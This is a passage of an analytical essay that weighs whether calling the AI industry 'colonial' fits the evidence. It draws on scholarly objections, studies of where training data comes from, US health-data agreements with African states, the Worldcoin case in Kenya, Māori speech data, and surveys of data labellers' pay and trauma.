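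Casilli also warned against treating every unequal international relation as neocolonial and formerly colonised countries as mere victims. In their 2021 survey, Couldry and Mejias count him as a fellow contributor to the "decolonial turn" and do not try to refute him. They praise Madianou's work on refugees for avoiding the mistakes he warned about, since she describes how people in the Global South resist.

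Half of the warning does not apply to their own theory, which concerns the extraction of data from anybody and so does not depend on every dealing between a rich country and a poor one being neocolonial. They are less convincing on the other half, because resistance is only one kind of agency. A government might invite a foreign company to build a data centre, bargain hard over the price of electricity, and benefit from the deal. A critic who recognises agency only when people resist still treats the company as the only party that makes plans.

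Given Casilli's warning, facts such as Indonesia's order to cut platform commissions and Mexico's ban on private lithium mining are relevant. His objection still holds as a requirement to prove, in each case, that an outsider is in control.

### If everyone is colonised

Scholars who accept that data practices are colonial raise a nearly opposite objection. In *Between Knowledge and Value*, published by E-International Relations, Catriona Gray argues that colonialism involved far more than a single act of appropriation that can be understood apart from its time and place. Capitalist ways of living and working also spread in the colonies, and governments tested techniques of rule there. In a longer article, *More than Extraction* (2023), she calls analogies with natural resource extraction "inapt" and says they hide the colonial relations that data practices reproduce now.

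Gray's main point is that dispossession does not affect everybody equally. Racialised people, meaning those whom others treat as a distinct and usually inferior race, face more surveillance and experimentation and get less protection for their data. The company behind the London runner's app and a border agency that requires an asylum seeker to give her fingerprints and hand over her phone both take intimate data about somebody's life. But the runner can delete her app, while the asylum seeker may lose her claim if she refuses.

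Gray's example of the European Union's AI Act needs correcting. She wrote that the proposed Act left out systems aimed at people on the move, but the law adopted in 2024 covers many such systems and classes them as high-risk. It still gives these people less protection than others and lets authorities register the systems out of public view, which supports her general point.

Halkort adds two distinctions that the theory of data colonialism lacks. The first is between those who benefited from historical colonialism and those who still struggle against its consequences. The second is between settler colonialism, in which the newcomers stay and take the land, and other kinds of colonialism.

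The best-known version of this complaint is Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's 2012 essay, *Decolonization is not a metaphor*. They argue that decolonisation means returning land and life to Indigenous peoples, and they object to scholars who use the word for reforming a curriculum or improving a society in general. They use the term "colonial equivocation" for describing different oppressed groups as colonised without explaining each group's relation to settler colonialism.

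The objection applies easily to data, although it was made about other subjects. If a white woman in Sydney and her Aboriginal neighbour use the same phone and the same company tracks them both, the theory of data colonialism counts both as colonial subjects. Yet the white woman's house stands on land that settlers took from Aboriginal people, so she has gained from one colonial seizure while suffering what Couldry and Mejias call another. If the word "colonialism" covers both women in the same sense, it hides the most important difference between them.

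Tuck and Yang's definition is too narrow for general use. Kenya and India recovered their territory and government decades ago, and when Ngũgĩ objected to English or Nkrumah to foreign control of an economy, neither was using the idea of colonialism loosely. Few people would tell either of them that only land was left to decolonise. But the warning about equivocation doesn't depend on the narrow definition, and it also applies to some decolonial AI. A laboratory that consults users about its toxicity filter may be doing good work, but the consultation doesn't return anything a coloniser took.

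Couldry and Mejias accept most of this complaint. In an interview published by LSE, they say that the new forms of oppression sit on top of old ones "that haven't gone away". They also defend general theories against the charge of flattening differences between places. In their 2021 survey, they say that they identify a force that seeks influence everywhere but do not claim that it works the same way everywhere. They find it curious that Calzati took their general observations for a colonising move.

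That is a fair defence of theorising, since a doctor can describe what a virus does without implying that every patient will be equally ill. But it leaves out that some people profit from data colonialism, while nobody profits from a neighbour's infection. Couldry and Mejias can say that some people suffer more from data colonialism than others, but their definition doesn't account for people who are on both sides of it, like the teacher with her technology shares or the woman in Sydney. Mollema's definition of AI colonialism fits these cases better, since he starts from injustices to particular groups.

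Critics on both sides therefore object to treating users in rich countries as colonial subjects. Slobodian thinks these users are too comfortable to fit the description, while Gray and Halkort think that applying it to them obscures the people who have a better claim to it. Neither objection is a reason to drop the comparison for former colonies and Indigenous peoples.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

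Much of this argument would continue even if everyone knew all the facts. Slobodian and Couldry could agree on every contract Google has signed and still disagree about whether to call the company colonial, because Slobodian is thinking of the political history of empires and Couldry of the function of taking resources. Evidence also can't settle whether colonialism requires violence. Writers keep proposing new labels as well, such as "digital imperialism", which Smyrnaios (2026) uses in *Beyond techno-feudalism* for much the same power.

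The word "colonialism" may move people to protest, and it draws attention to former colonies, while "capitalism" draws attention to owners and workers. But choosing either word doesn't establish any facts. Asking what finding would change a speaker's mind helps show whether they are making a factual claim. Someone who calls AI companies colonial because they take things on a vast scale, and would do so whoever gained, is recommending a use of the word. By contrast, a survey could refute the claim that Kenyans do the industry's worst jobs for less than they could earn elsewhere.

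The debate raises four factual questions: whose data the industry uses, whose labour and resources it uses, who has control, and whose values the systems carry. Answering each one requires a comparison, because a harm that fell equally on rural Americans and rural Kenyans would be serious but would not be evidence of a colonial pattern.

| Question | Findings that would support the colonial comparison | Findings that would count against it |
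| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose data? | People in former colonies supply valuable data on worse terms than others and get little of the gain. | Most of the data comes from rich countries, or the people who supply it can refuse or share in the proceeds. |
| Whose labour and resources? | The worst jobs and the worst pollution fall mainly on former colonies, and colonial history helps to explain why. | Rich countries bear similar burdens, or the work pays clearly better than what else is available locally. |
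| Whose control? | Foreign companies or governments can cut off AI services that a country needs, or use them to direct its policy. | The country can change suppliers, run its own models or enforce its own rules. |
| Whose values? | AI systems favour Western languages and norms, and users elsewhere cannot easily correct them. | Systems adapt to local languages and norms, or developers fix the bias when they try. |

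## Whose data trains AI systems, and who gains from it

Researchers have measured where much AI training data comes from, and the former colonies don't appear to be the main supplier, at least of text. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the colonial comparison, in which poor countries supply raw data and rich countries turn it into products, much as foreign mills turned the colonies' cotton into cloth.

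### Who makes the datasets

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest audit so far. Volunteer researchers from the Data Provenance Initiative checked by hand 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Nearly all were text datasets of the kind developers use to refine a language model after its first training; 95 were speech and 104 were video. For each dataset, the researchers recorded which organisations made it and where those organisations were headquartered.

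North American and European organisations made the datasets that hold 93 per cent of the text, 61 per cent of the speech and 60 per cent of the video. African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of each. Longpre and colleagues also calculated Gini coefficients of 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, where 0 would mean that every country contributed equally and 1 that a single country contributed everything. More countries contribute every year, but none of these figures has improved significantly since 2013.

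The audit classifies datasets by where their makers are based, not where the people whose words are in them live. If a Californian company recorded 1,000 hours of Hausa in northern Nigeria and published them, the audit would list them as 1,000 North American hours. A tiny African share could therefore mean that nobody collects African data or that foreigners collect it, which are very different complaints. The problem is worst for speech and video, because about 70 per cent of both comes from YouTube, where people upload from all over the world.

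Longpre and colleagues also found that over 80 per cent of the material carries some restriction on commercial use at its source, even where the finished dataset has a permissive licence. For some videos, this is probably evidence of taking without permission. But much of the restricted text was generated by AI models whose owners, including OpenAI in San Francisco, forbid customers to build competing products with it, so the dataset makers ignored the terms of AI companies.

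### Which languages are on the web

Language is a rougher guide to where the words come from. Developers have trained many language models on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's regular copies of a large part of the web. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each make up less than a thousandth of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The total of 1.7 billion speakers is approximate, since the table has speaker estimates for only seven of the languages. Eight languages have shares that round to 0.0000 per cent, which in a crawl of two billion pages means fewer than 1,000 pages each. They include Swati, an official language of South Africa and Eswatini, and two extinct languages, Gothic and Sumerian. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites and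 Spanish, in second place, at 6 per cent.

These shares depend on software that guesses each page's language, and it tends to be least reliable for small languages. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduces a new test of such software, covering 109 languages.

A bigger difficulty is that a page's language does not show where it was written. Nigerian newspapers publish mostly in English, and nearly all of Latin America writes in Spanish or Portuguese. Africa therefore supplies more text than is written in African languages, though nobody knows how much more. Common Crawl also sorts pages by continent, but it can do this only for addresses tied to a region, such as a country's own domain, and not for those ending in .com or .net. Even if a tenth of all English websites came from former colonies in Africa and Asia, which is only a guess, they would make up about 5 per cent of the web.

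No part of the Global South dominates the supply of training text as Potosí once dominated the supply of silver. A developer who lost every page written in Africa would still have nearly all of their training text. This counts against the idea that AI companies grew rich mainly from the South's writing. It removes an easy argument for the legacy claim but doesn't affect Couldry and Mejias's new-stage claim.

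The same figures strengthen the complaint about exclusion. Swati speakers get a worse product because developers have so little data in their language. A developer would address extraction by collecting less data and exclusion by collecting more, so a critic can consistently make both complaints, but not about the same data.

A reasonable reply is that quantity is a poor measure of value. Another million pages of English adds almost nothing to a model, while a few hundred hours of recorded speech in a rare language may make a product in that language possible. The most valuable data in poor countries also may not be text.

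### Health records for health aid

In September 2025 the American government, which had dismantled its aid agency USAID, announced a plan to replace its health programmes abroad with five-year agreements negotiated with each country. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes their aim as moving each country from American funding to its own. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries that had signed by October 2026, 25 of them African. The State Department has published several of the main texts but not the data-sharing agreements that go with them.

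ProPublica's *“Digital Colonialism”* (2026) reports that Uganda will receive $1.7 billion over five years, with funding lower than before and falling every year. In return, American officials and their contractors get direct access for seven years to nine of the country's health data systems, including the one that manages individuals' medical records. Kenya, the first country to sign an agreement, also promised seven years of data in exchange for five years of funding. America's older HIV programme had built its own systems for anonymised data, separate from governments' records, whereas the new agreements give America access to the governments' systems.

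American officials say they need the data to track outbreaks and audit spending. The embassy in Nairobi said it would receive only aggregated data, meaning totals with no names attached, Semafor reported. The Kenyan text also lets the Americans use the data only for purposes listed in the main agreement, according to the newspaper People Daily. But a legal analysis, *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (2025), found that the framework appears to permit broad access despite its stated aim.

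These agreements look more colonial than an app's terms of service because refusing them can do more harm. Nobody owes Uganda American money, but a country that declines these terms may run short of HIV drugs. "If you don't take it, you're going to die," the Ugandan lawyer Frank Ssekamwa told ProPublica.

The gains also seem to be divided in a familiar way. Some countries signed separate agreements to send samples of dangerous germs, which companies can use to develop vaccines. In five of the six agreements that ProPublica read, a country that supplies the crucial sample will get the resulting medicine only after the United States has met its own needs. Only Nigeria obtained a commitment to help it get priority access. The State Department replied that every agreement has provisions for sharing benefits.

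Several governments refused the terms of U.S. health aid. Zimbabwe withdrew in February 2026 and called the terms "asymmetrical", according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026). Ghana withdrew in April, after the United States had asked for 25 years of health records in exchange for five years of funding. Ten American entities would have had access to the records without needing Ghana's approval each time. The article comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in embarrassing Washington, but the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, also reports that both countries withdrew over data and specimens.

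Zambia held out and got better terms. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that it signed in October, after the United States had agreed to drop the clauses on patient data and specimens, and will receive $1.52 billion. The United States could evidently run a health programme without those clauses. On 8 December 2026, Kenya's High Court annulled the Kenyan agreement. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that the judge found too little public participation, held that the data-sharing agreement itself violated the constitution, and refused the government's request for a 30-day delay. One petitioner had argued that no Kenyan court or regulator could recall the data once it had left the country, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026).

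So African countries could refuse, but those that did lost aid, and ProPublica describes the loss as devastating. A government that has to choose between its patients' privacy and their treatment is not bargaining freely. "Neocolonialism" seems a fair word for the attempt, since an outsider used money to try to direct how a state runs its own records. "AI colonialism" fits badly, because the stated purposes are disease control and auditing, and training AI models is at most a possible later use. It's also not clear who would profit. Five large pharmaceutical companies co-sponsored the event that launched the strategy, which is a reason for suspicion but only weak evidence that they would benefit.

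Patients in rich countries have been treated unfairly too. A London hospital trust gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 Britain's data regulator found that the trust had broken the law. But the trust had not been threatened with losing its HIV clinic if it refused.

### Iris scans in Kenya

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to found. It scans people's irises with a sphere called the Orb so that they can prove online that they are human and not an AI program. In Kenya, each person who agreed to a scan received 25 tokens, worth about 8,000 shillings, according to the Nairobi Law Monthly. That was roughly half a month's minimum wage for a labourer in Nairobi. World offered Germans the same number of tokens, worth about an afternoon's pay at the German minimum wage.

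Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to stop processing new biometric data in August 2023 (JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023)). The court's full judgment, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), found that the companies had begun scanning without registering as the law required and without properly assessing the risks to privacy. When the regulator told them to restrict their processing, they replied that they would continue.

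The judge also found the consent the companies had obtained invalid. Kenyan law requires consent to be free, specific and informed. The companies had tied it to a payment and explained too little, and the people operating the Orbs often installed the app and accepted the terms for the person being scanned. This closely resembles the empty formality of the Requerimiento, though again without the threat.

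The court ordered the companies to destroy the data under the regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed on 20 January 2026 that they had done so, according to *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin*, a statement from the Katiba Institute, one of the groups that brought the case. However, deleting iris scans doesn't change any iris-recognition software already trained on them.

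The case is strong evidence that a company took intimate data from poor people on bad terms. It is less clearly evidence of a colonial pattern. Regulators in Spain and Portugal also halted the scans, seven months after Kenya did, so Europeans had the same complaint. But Kenyans were under more pressure to accept, because the same 25 tokens are much harder to turn down in Nairobi than in Munich. On the other hand, a Kenyan court made an American company delete the data it had collected, and colonial subjects usually had no such remedy.

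### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, held decades of recordings in te reo Māori, many of elders who had grown up with the language before schools punished children for speaking it. Transcribing them all by hand would have taken years, so Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the station, and his partner Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian engineer, decided to build a speech recogniser. Karen Hao tells their story in the last part of her series.

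A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text. In 2018 the station held a competition for community groups to record phrases, and in ten days about 2,500 people read some 200,000 of them, or 310 hours of speech. Using free software from Mozilla, the team built a system that was right about 86 per cent of the time, and later versions reached 92 per cent. People contributed recordings because they knew the station, and they had some idea of how it would use them.

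Lionbridge, an American firm that gathers data for technology companies, soon offered Māori speakers about $45 an hour for recordings. Te Hiku refused to co-operate and urged others to do the same. Jones and Mahelona feared that foreign companies would sell the language back to the people whose grandparents had lost it.

Te Hiku also didn't want to publish the recordings under an ordinary open licence, because the largest companies are best able to use free data. Instead it wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it. Anyone who wants access has to ask, respect Māori values, use the data only as the speakers agreed, and pass the benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku would probably approve a request from a Māori school and refuse one from a company making surveillance tools.

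The community gained a way to transcribe its archive, an app that helps learners with pronunciation, and skilled jobs in a poor region. In 2019 the New Zealand government gave the project NZ$13 million to develop the tools further and extend the work to other Pacific languages. Selling 310 hours at $45 each would have brought in $13,950 but none of these benefits.

The licence can protect only the data that Te Hiku holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, an open-weight speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Its published list of training data includes 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what the competition had collected. Some of those hours may not be Māori, since OpenAI admitted that its software had mistaken much English for Welsh, but nobody had asked the Māori speakers in the rest for permission. Te Hiku also had advantages that few communities have,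 including a trusted radio station, a technically gifted founder and a rich government willing to pay.

### Who gets paid

The best-known payments for training data have gone to companies in rich countries. Google agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The people who wrote Reddit's posts got none of the $60 million, whether they were American or Kenyan, so on this point the division is between owners and writers, as Slobodian would expect.

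Authors have done somewhat better. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Only books registered in time with the United States Copyright Office qualified. A novelist in Nairobi whose publisher had not registered her book would get nothing, even if it was in the same pirate library as a New York bestseller. Many French and British authors got nothing for the same reason, so the rule favours people inside the American legal system more than it singles out former colonies.

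Individuals in poor countries can sometimes sell data directly. Karya, a non-profit organisation in India, has paid villagers about $5 an hour to record speech in their own languages, plus a share of the proceeds when it resells the recordings. The hourly rate is many times the local minimum wage, but a fraction of what Lionbridge offered Māori speakers in New Zealand for the same work.

### Borrowing the rules for plants

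*Preventing AI Extractivism* (Schulz and Loewen-Colón, 2026) argues for combining Indigenous data justice with access and benefit-sharing, the system that governs genetic resources. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty, a company that wants to study a medicinal plant generally needs consent first and must agree with the providers on how to share any earnings. The protocol also covers Indigenous peoples' traditional knowledge of such plants.

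Applying such a rule to AI would make licences like Te Hiku's standard. A developer who wanted a community's recordings would have to ask permission, and the community could demand money, a working product in its language, or a say in later uses. This goes further than the CARE principles, which set out how researchers should behave but don't create a contract that anyone can enforce.

It would work less well for text from the web. A botanist knows which plant he picked, but a model is trained on billions of pages, and no one can say what a particular community's pages contributed to a particular answer. A levy like the one on South African rooibos could avoid this problem. Since 2019 the rooibos industry has paid 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive to the Khoi and San peoples, whose ancestors knew the plant's uses. The payments don't depend on tracing that knowledge to particular families.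 A levy of 0.1 per cent on an AI company with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, though governments would still have to agree on who should receive it.

The precedent has two other weaknesses. The United States never ratified the convention on which the protocol rests, so a similar treaty might not bind the companies that matter most. States also often control access to genetic resources, which does little to reassure a people that distrusts its government.

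### What an audit would have to record

Most audits cover public datasets, while the leading developers keep much of their training data secret. The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main web domains they copied. These summaries will help researchers see whose websites the companies use, but they won't show whether the people who wrote the pages agreed, what anyone paid them, or how much the pages were worth to the developer.

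Whether data has been appropriated depends on the terms on which it was obtained as well as the amount. Africa's share of a dataset could be 20 per cent and come from well-paid volunteers, or 0.1 per cent and come from patients who never knew their data had been taken. The Kenyan judge could call World's scans unlawful because she had evidence of how the company had asked for them, what it had offered and what the regulator had told it. Nobody has assembled similar evidence for the data used to train any major language model.

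## Who does the data work and who bears the environmental costs

There is better evidence about the people who label data than about the people it came from. Workers have shown journalists their payslips, answered researchers' surveys and taken companies to court. Much of this evidence comes from Kenya, where a set of contracts worth only about $200,000 has become the best-known case in the industry.

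### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Some described child abuse, torture or suicide. About three dozen workers labelled the passages, and OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such text, which it later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the terms of this work, based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

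OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Junior labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior staff who checked their labels took home up to $2. Workers therefore took home about 11 to 16 per cent of the contract rate. Sama said that pay after tax ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, which would be 12 to 30 per cent, but it declined to say which jobs paid near the top.

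Sama said the $12.50 an hour also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Even so, wages were a small part of what OpenAI paid. At that rate, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. An extra $1.44 an hour would have at least doubled a junior labeller's pay and cost about $23,000 in total. About a year later, OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at $29 billion.

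The workers said they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that its staff could see licensed therapists at any time.

Sama also defended the pay, saying its workers earned $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage, BigDATAwire reported. Perrigo compared the hourly figures with the $1.52 minimum for a Nairobi receptionist, and junior labellers took home less than that. Kenya sets different minimum wages for different jobs and places, so both comparisons could be accurate.

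Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. This followed a separate project in which OpenAI had asked it to collect sexual and violent images, some illegal. OpenAI blamed the illegal ones on a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

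So the labellers had reason to want the job, bad as it was, and would not have been better off if OpenAI had never come to Nairobi. But that doesn't show that the terms were fair. If the right comparison is with fair dealing, as Butt suggests for historical colonialism, the $23,000 gives a rough idea of how little OpenAI would have had to spend to treat the labellers more fairly.

### Surveys in Africa and Latin America

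One client's contracts can't show what is normal. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers through a workers' collective's messaging channel. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) wrote their questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent it to its network. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) surveyed Latin American workers by posting a questionnaire as a paid task on Microworkers.com, an American website for small online jobs.

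| Survey | Who answered | Pay from data work | Local comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya, December 2025 (Wilson and colleagues) | 134 workers, about half of them working 40 to 60 hours a week | Most commonly $200–300 a month | Average wage of $540 a month |
| Mostly Kenya, 2024–25 (Pidoux and colleagues) | 81 workers, nearly all current or former content moderators | Most commonly $251–500 a month | Average earnings of $590 a month |
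| Venezuela, 2021–22 (Tubaro and colleagues) | 214 workers | $70 a month on average | Average wage of $138 a month |
| Argentina, 2021–22 (same study) | 220 workers, mostly part-time | $83 a month on average | Average formal wage of $614 a month |
| Brazil, 2023 (same study) | 477 workers, mostly part-time | $112 a month on average | Average income of $524 a month |

The Kenyan samples probably over-represent people with grievances, since both teams recruited through workers' organisations and 67 of the 81 people in the union's survey were unemployed. Pidoux and colleagues call their survey exploratory. They also mapped 17 firms that operate across 43 African countries and mostly serve North American and European clients, but the map lists one firm as having more than three million employees, which cannot be right.

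The Kenyan averages are a high benchmark, because official wage statistics mainly cover formal jobs and most Kenyans work informally, usually for less. Still, the two surveys and the Sama payslips, which cover different people over about four years, all show that a Kenyan data worker typically earns a few hundred dollars a month.

They also agree that the work puts workers under strain. In Wilson and colleagues' survey, 89 of the 134 workers saw graphic content, 60 of them every day, and those who saw more of it did not earn more. Of the 63 workers who told Pidoux and colleagues about their problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 52 feared reprisals if they spoke up. That fear is reasonable, because 15 of 63 workers had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes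 workers "on the bench", whom the company suspends without pay but expects to stay available, sometimes for months. It gives no sample size, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

Surprisingly, 79 of Wilson and colleagues' respondents said they had worked directly for a large technology company, 51 of them for OpenAI. Pidoux and colleagues noticed that some moderators named both Facebook and the outsourcing firm as their employer, because they did Facebook's work under the outsourcing firm's contract. The 51 respondents who named OpenAI may also have worked for it through another company.

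Elsewhere, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), the labour rights organisation Equidem spoke to 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* says that 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 separate incidents of psychological harm, such as panic attacks and depression. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them.

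In 2023, The Washington Post interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said that the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled their payments. Scale AI says that its hourly rates equal or exceed the local minimum wage, according to AFP (2025), but this does not address the complaints about missing or late payments.

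### Venezuelan annotators

Companies found their most desperate data workers in Venezuela. Oil prices fell in the mid-2010s, political instability and sanctions worsened the economic crisis that followed, and by 2022 the average wage no longer covered a household's basic food. The crisis drove so many Venezuelans to online labour platforms that, on some platforms, they made up nearly three quarters of the workers preparing data for AI.

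Tubaro and colleagues found that 63 per cent of their Venezuelan respondents had university degrees, often in engineering or computing. Data work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelans, compared with about a third of respondents in Argentina and Brazil. Argentines mostly saved the dollars they earned, while Venezuelans mostly spent them on necessities. Some Venezuelans solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds a puzzle, they would earn 18 to 54 cents an hour.

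The pay is miserable, but colonialism explains little of it. Venezuela has been independent of Spain for about two centuries. A dependency theorist could fairly reply that an economy dependent on exporting one raw material was always vulnerable to this kind of collapse. But clients used Venezuelans because they were educated, online and poor, and would presumably have used Norwegians if they had been in the same position.

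Respondents in Brazil earned an average of $112 a month for about 15.5 hours of work a week, or roughly $1.67 an hour. That is a little more than the minimum wage at the time, which was worth about $1.35 an hour for a full working week. But a few high earners raise the average, and many people on the platform earned almost nothing.

### Kenya's courts and the end of Sama

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook content moderator, sued Sama over working conditions in May 2022. According to Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, arguing that Facebook's owner, Meta, was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. More joined them, and in 2024 a senior psychiatrist in Nairobi diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. That year, Kenya's Court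 of Appeal also ruled that the country's courts could hear the claims against Meta. In a separate suit, 30 former moderators are asking for 3.6 billion shillings in total, about $930,000 each, according to Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

These cases mostly concern social media moderation, but platforms use moderators' decisions to train automatic filters, and 18 of the moderators in Pidoux and colleagues' survey also labelled data.

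Sama gave up content moderation in 2023 but kept labelling images, including for Meta. After Meta ended that contract, Sama announced in April 2026 that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). By November it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors described in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

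The workers' lawsuits may well have hurt Sama, but more than a thousand people lost their jobs when one client left, which suggests the company had little independence. Its liquidation also makes Meta's liability more important, because a bankrupt contractor may have little left to pay anyone. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the Oversight Lab, an organisation that works on technology companies' accountability in Africa, has called for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing firms.

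Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side against the moderators because it wants outsourcing jobs. If so, this fits Nkrumah's idea of neocolonialism better than low wages do, because a foreign company's power to leave would be influencing what a state does for its own citizens. But Kenya has many unemployed young people, so its government has its own reasons to want those jobs, and its courts have let the moderators' claims go ahead.

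### Local alternatives, and data work in rich countries

Sama used to claim that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Vota (2026) questions this claim in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of the increase the job caused, because young people's incomes tend to rise anyway, especially if they were unemployed at the start.

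A randomised trial in Nairobi is probably the best evidence against the view that this work is simply exploitation. Economists at MIT ran it before the OpenAI contracts and found that people whom Sama trained and referred for jobs later earned more on average than a comparable group without the referral. The trial doesn't cover the psychological harm of reading about child abuse, or how Sama divided the contract price with its workers.

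People in rich countries do data work too, and make some of the same complaints. Contractors for Mercor, an American company that recruits people to train AI models, told Business Insider in 2025 that $16 an hour was particularly low, since some of them had earned up to $60 on earlier projects. One said a new project paid $5 an hour less than the last for the same tasks. They took the work because they needed the money. Sixteen dollars is still about eleven times what the best-paid junior labellers in Nairobi took home per hour. American living costs are much higher, but the pay gap is larger than the difference in living costs.

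The higher rates reflect a change in what developers need. Additional simple labels do little to improve a model that already recognises hate speech, but it can still improve when a lawyer corrects its contracts or a doctor marks its diagnoses. Models also label much of the simpler material, and some developers rely heavily on synthetic data, which made up about 40 per cent of the training material for Microsoft's Phi-4, according to Wilson and colleagues.

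This should reduce the industry's reliance on badly paid labelling, but it may not help the people who did it. In March 2024 Remotasks closed the accounts of thousands of workers in African countries, according to Data Workers, a project in which data workers document their own industry. A Kenyan who has labelled images for eight years has no credential that a specialist recruiter would recognise. If the good jobs go to American doctors and software does the bad ones, critics will complain that workers like these are excluded rather than exploited.

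### Low pay or a colonial pattern

Most of the survey findings are evidence of low pay and weak bargaining power in general. American and Spanish moderators have also sued over psychological harm, and companies everywhere use short contracts when the law allows it. But four findings point to something more specific.

- **Where firms go.** Pidoux and colleagues note that outsourcing companies choose places partly for low wages and partly for historical ties, often colonial ones, as between France and Madagascar. English in Kenya and the Philippines has a similar origin. Venezuela doesn't fit, and none of these studies compares countries with similar wages but different colonial histories.
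- **Who gets the better tasks.** An older survey that Tubaro and colleagues cite found that workers on the same platforms averaged $4.70 an hour in North America and $1.33 in Africa. Stiffer competition in poorer countries explains part of the gap. But clients also reserve some of the best-paid tasks for residents of particular countries, and some Venezuelans disguise their location to get them. A rule that excludes people by country, whatever their skill, is closer to a colonial ranking than a low wage is.
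- **Whom the work protects.** African moderators mostly filter content for users in richer countries, while platforms spend little on moderating African languages. Gathimba describes the case of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after Facebook posts had identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to rebels. His son is suing Meta in Nairobi.
- **How soon anyone pays.** Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay American moderators $52 million, less than two years after the first of them sued. Motaung filed his case in 2022, and Kenyan moderators were still asking for compensation in November 2026.

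The third seems to me the most telling, because the labour market doesn't explain it. Companies buy cheap labour wherever they find it, but a company that has hired people in Nairobi to protect users elsewhere could hire more of them to protect Ethiopians.

### Where the data centres are

Mollema's ecological argument, that poor countries suffer the damage and rich ones enjoy the benefits, mostly fails for data centres. These are concentrated in the United States, Western Europe and China. Wilson and colleagues cite a projection that the United States alone will account for more than half of global investment in data centres over five years. The people affected by the noise, new power lines and demand for water mostly live in places like Virginia and Ireland.

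Concentration in rich countries therefore weakens the claim about local damage, but it strengthens the claim about unequal benefits. Facebook had about 384 million users in India in early 2025, more than anywhere else, yet most of Meta's infrastructure and revenue is in the United States. (Who owns the computing power, and whether that makes other countries dependent, is a separate matter.)

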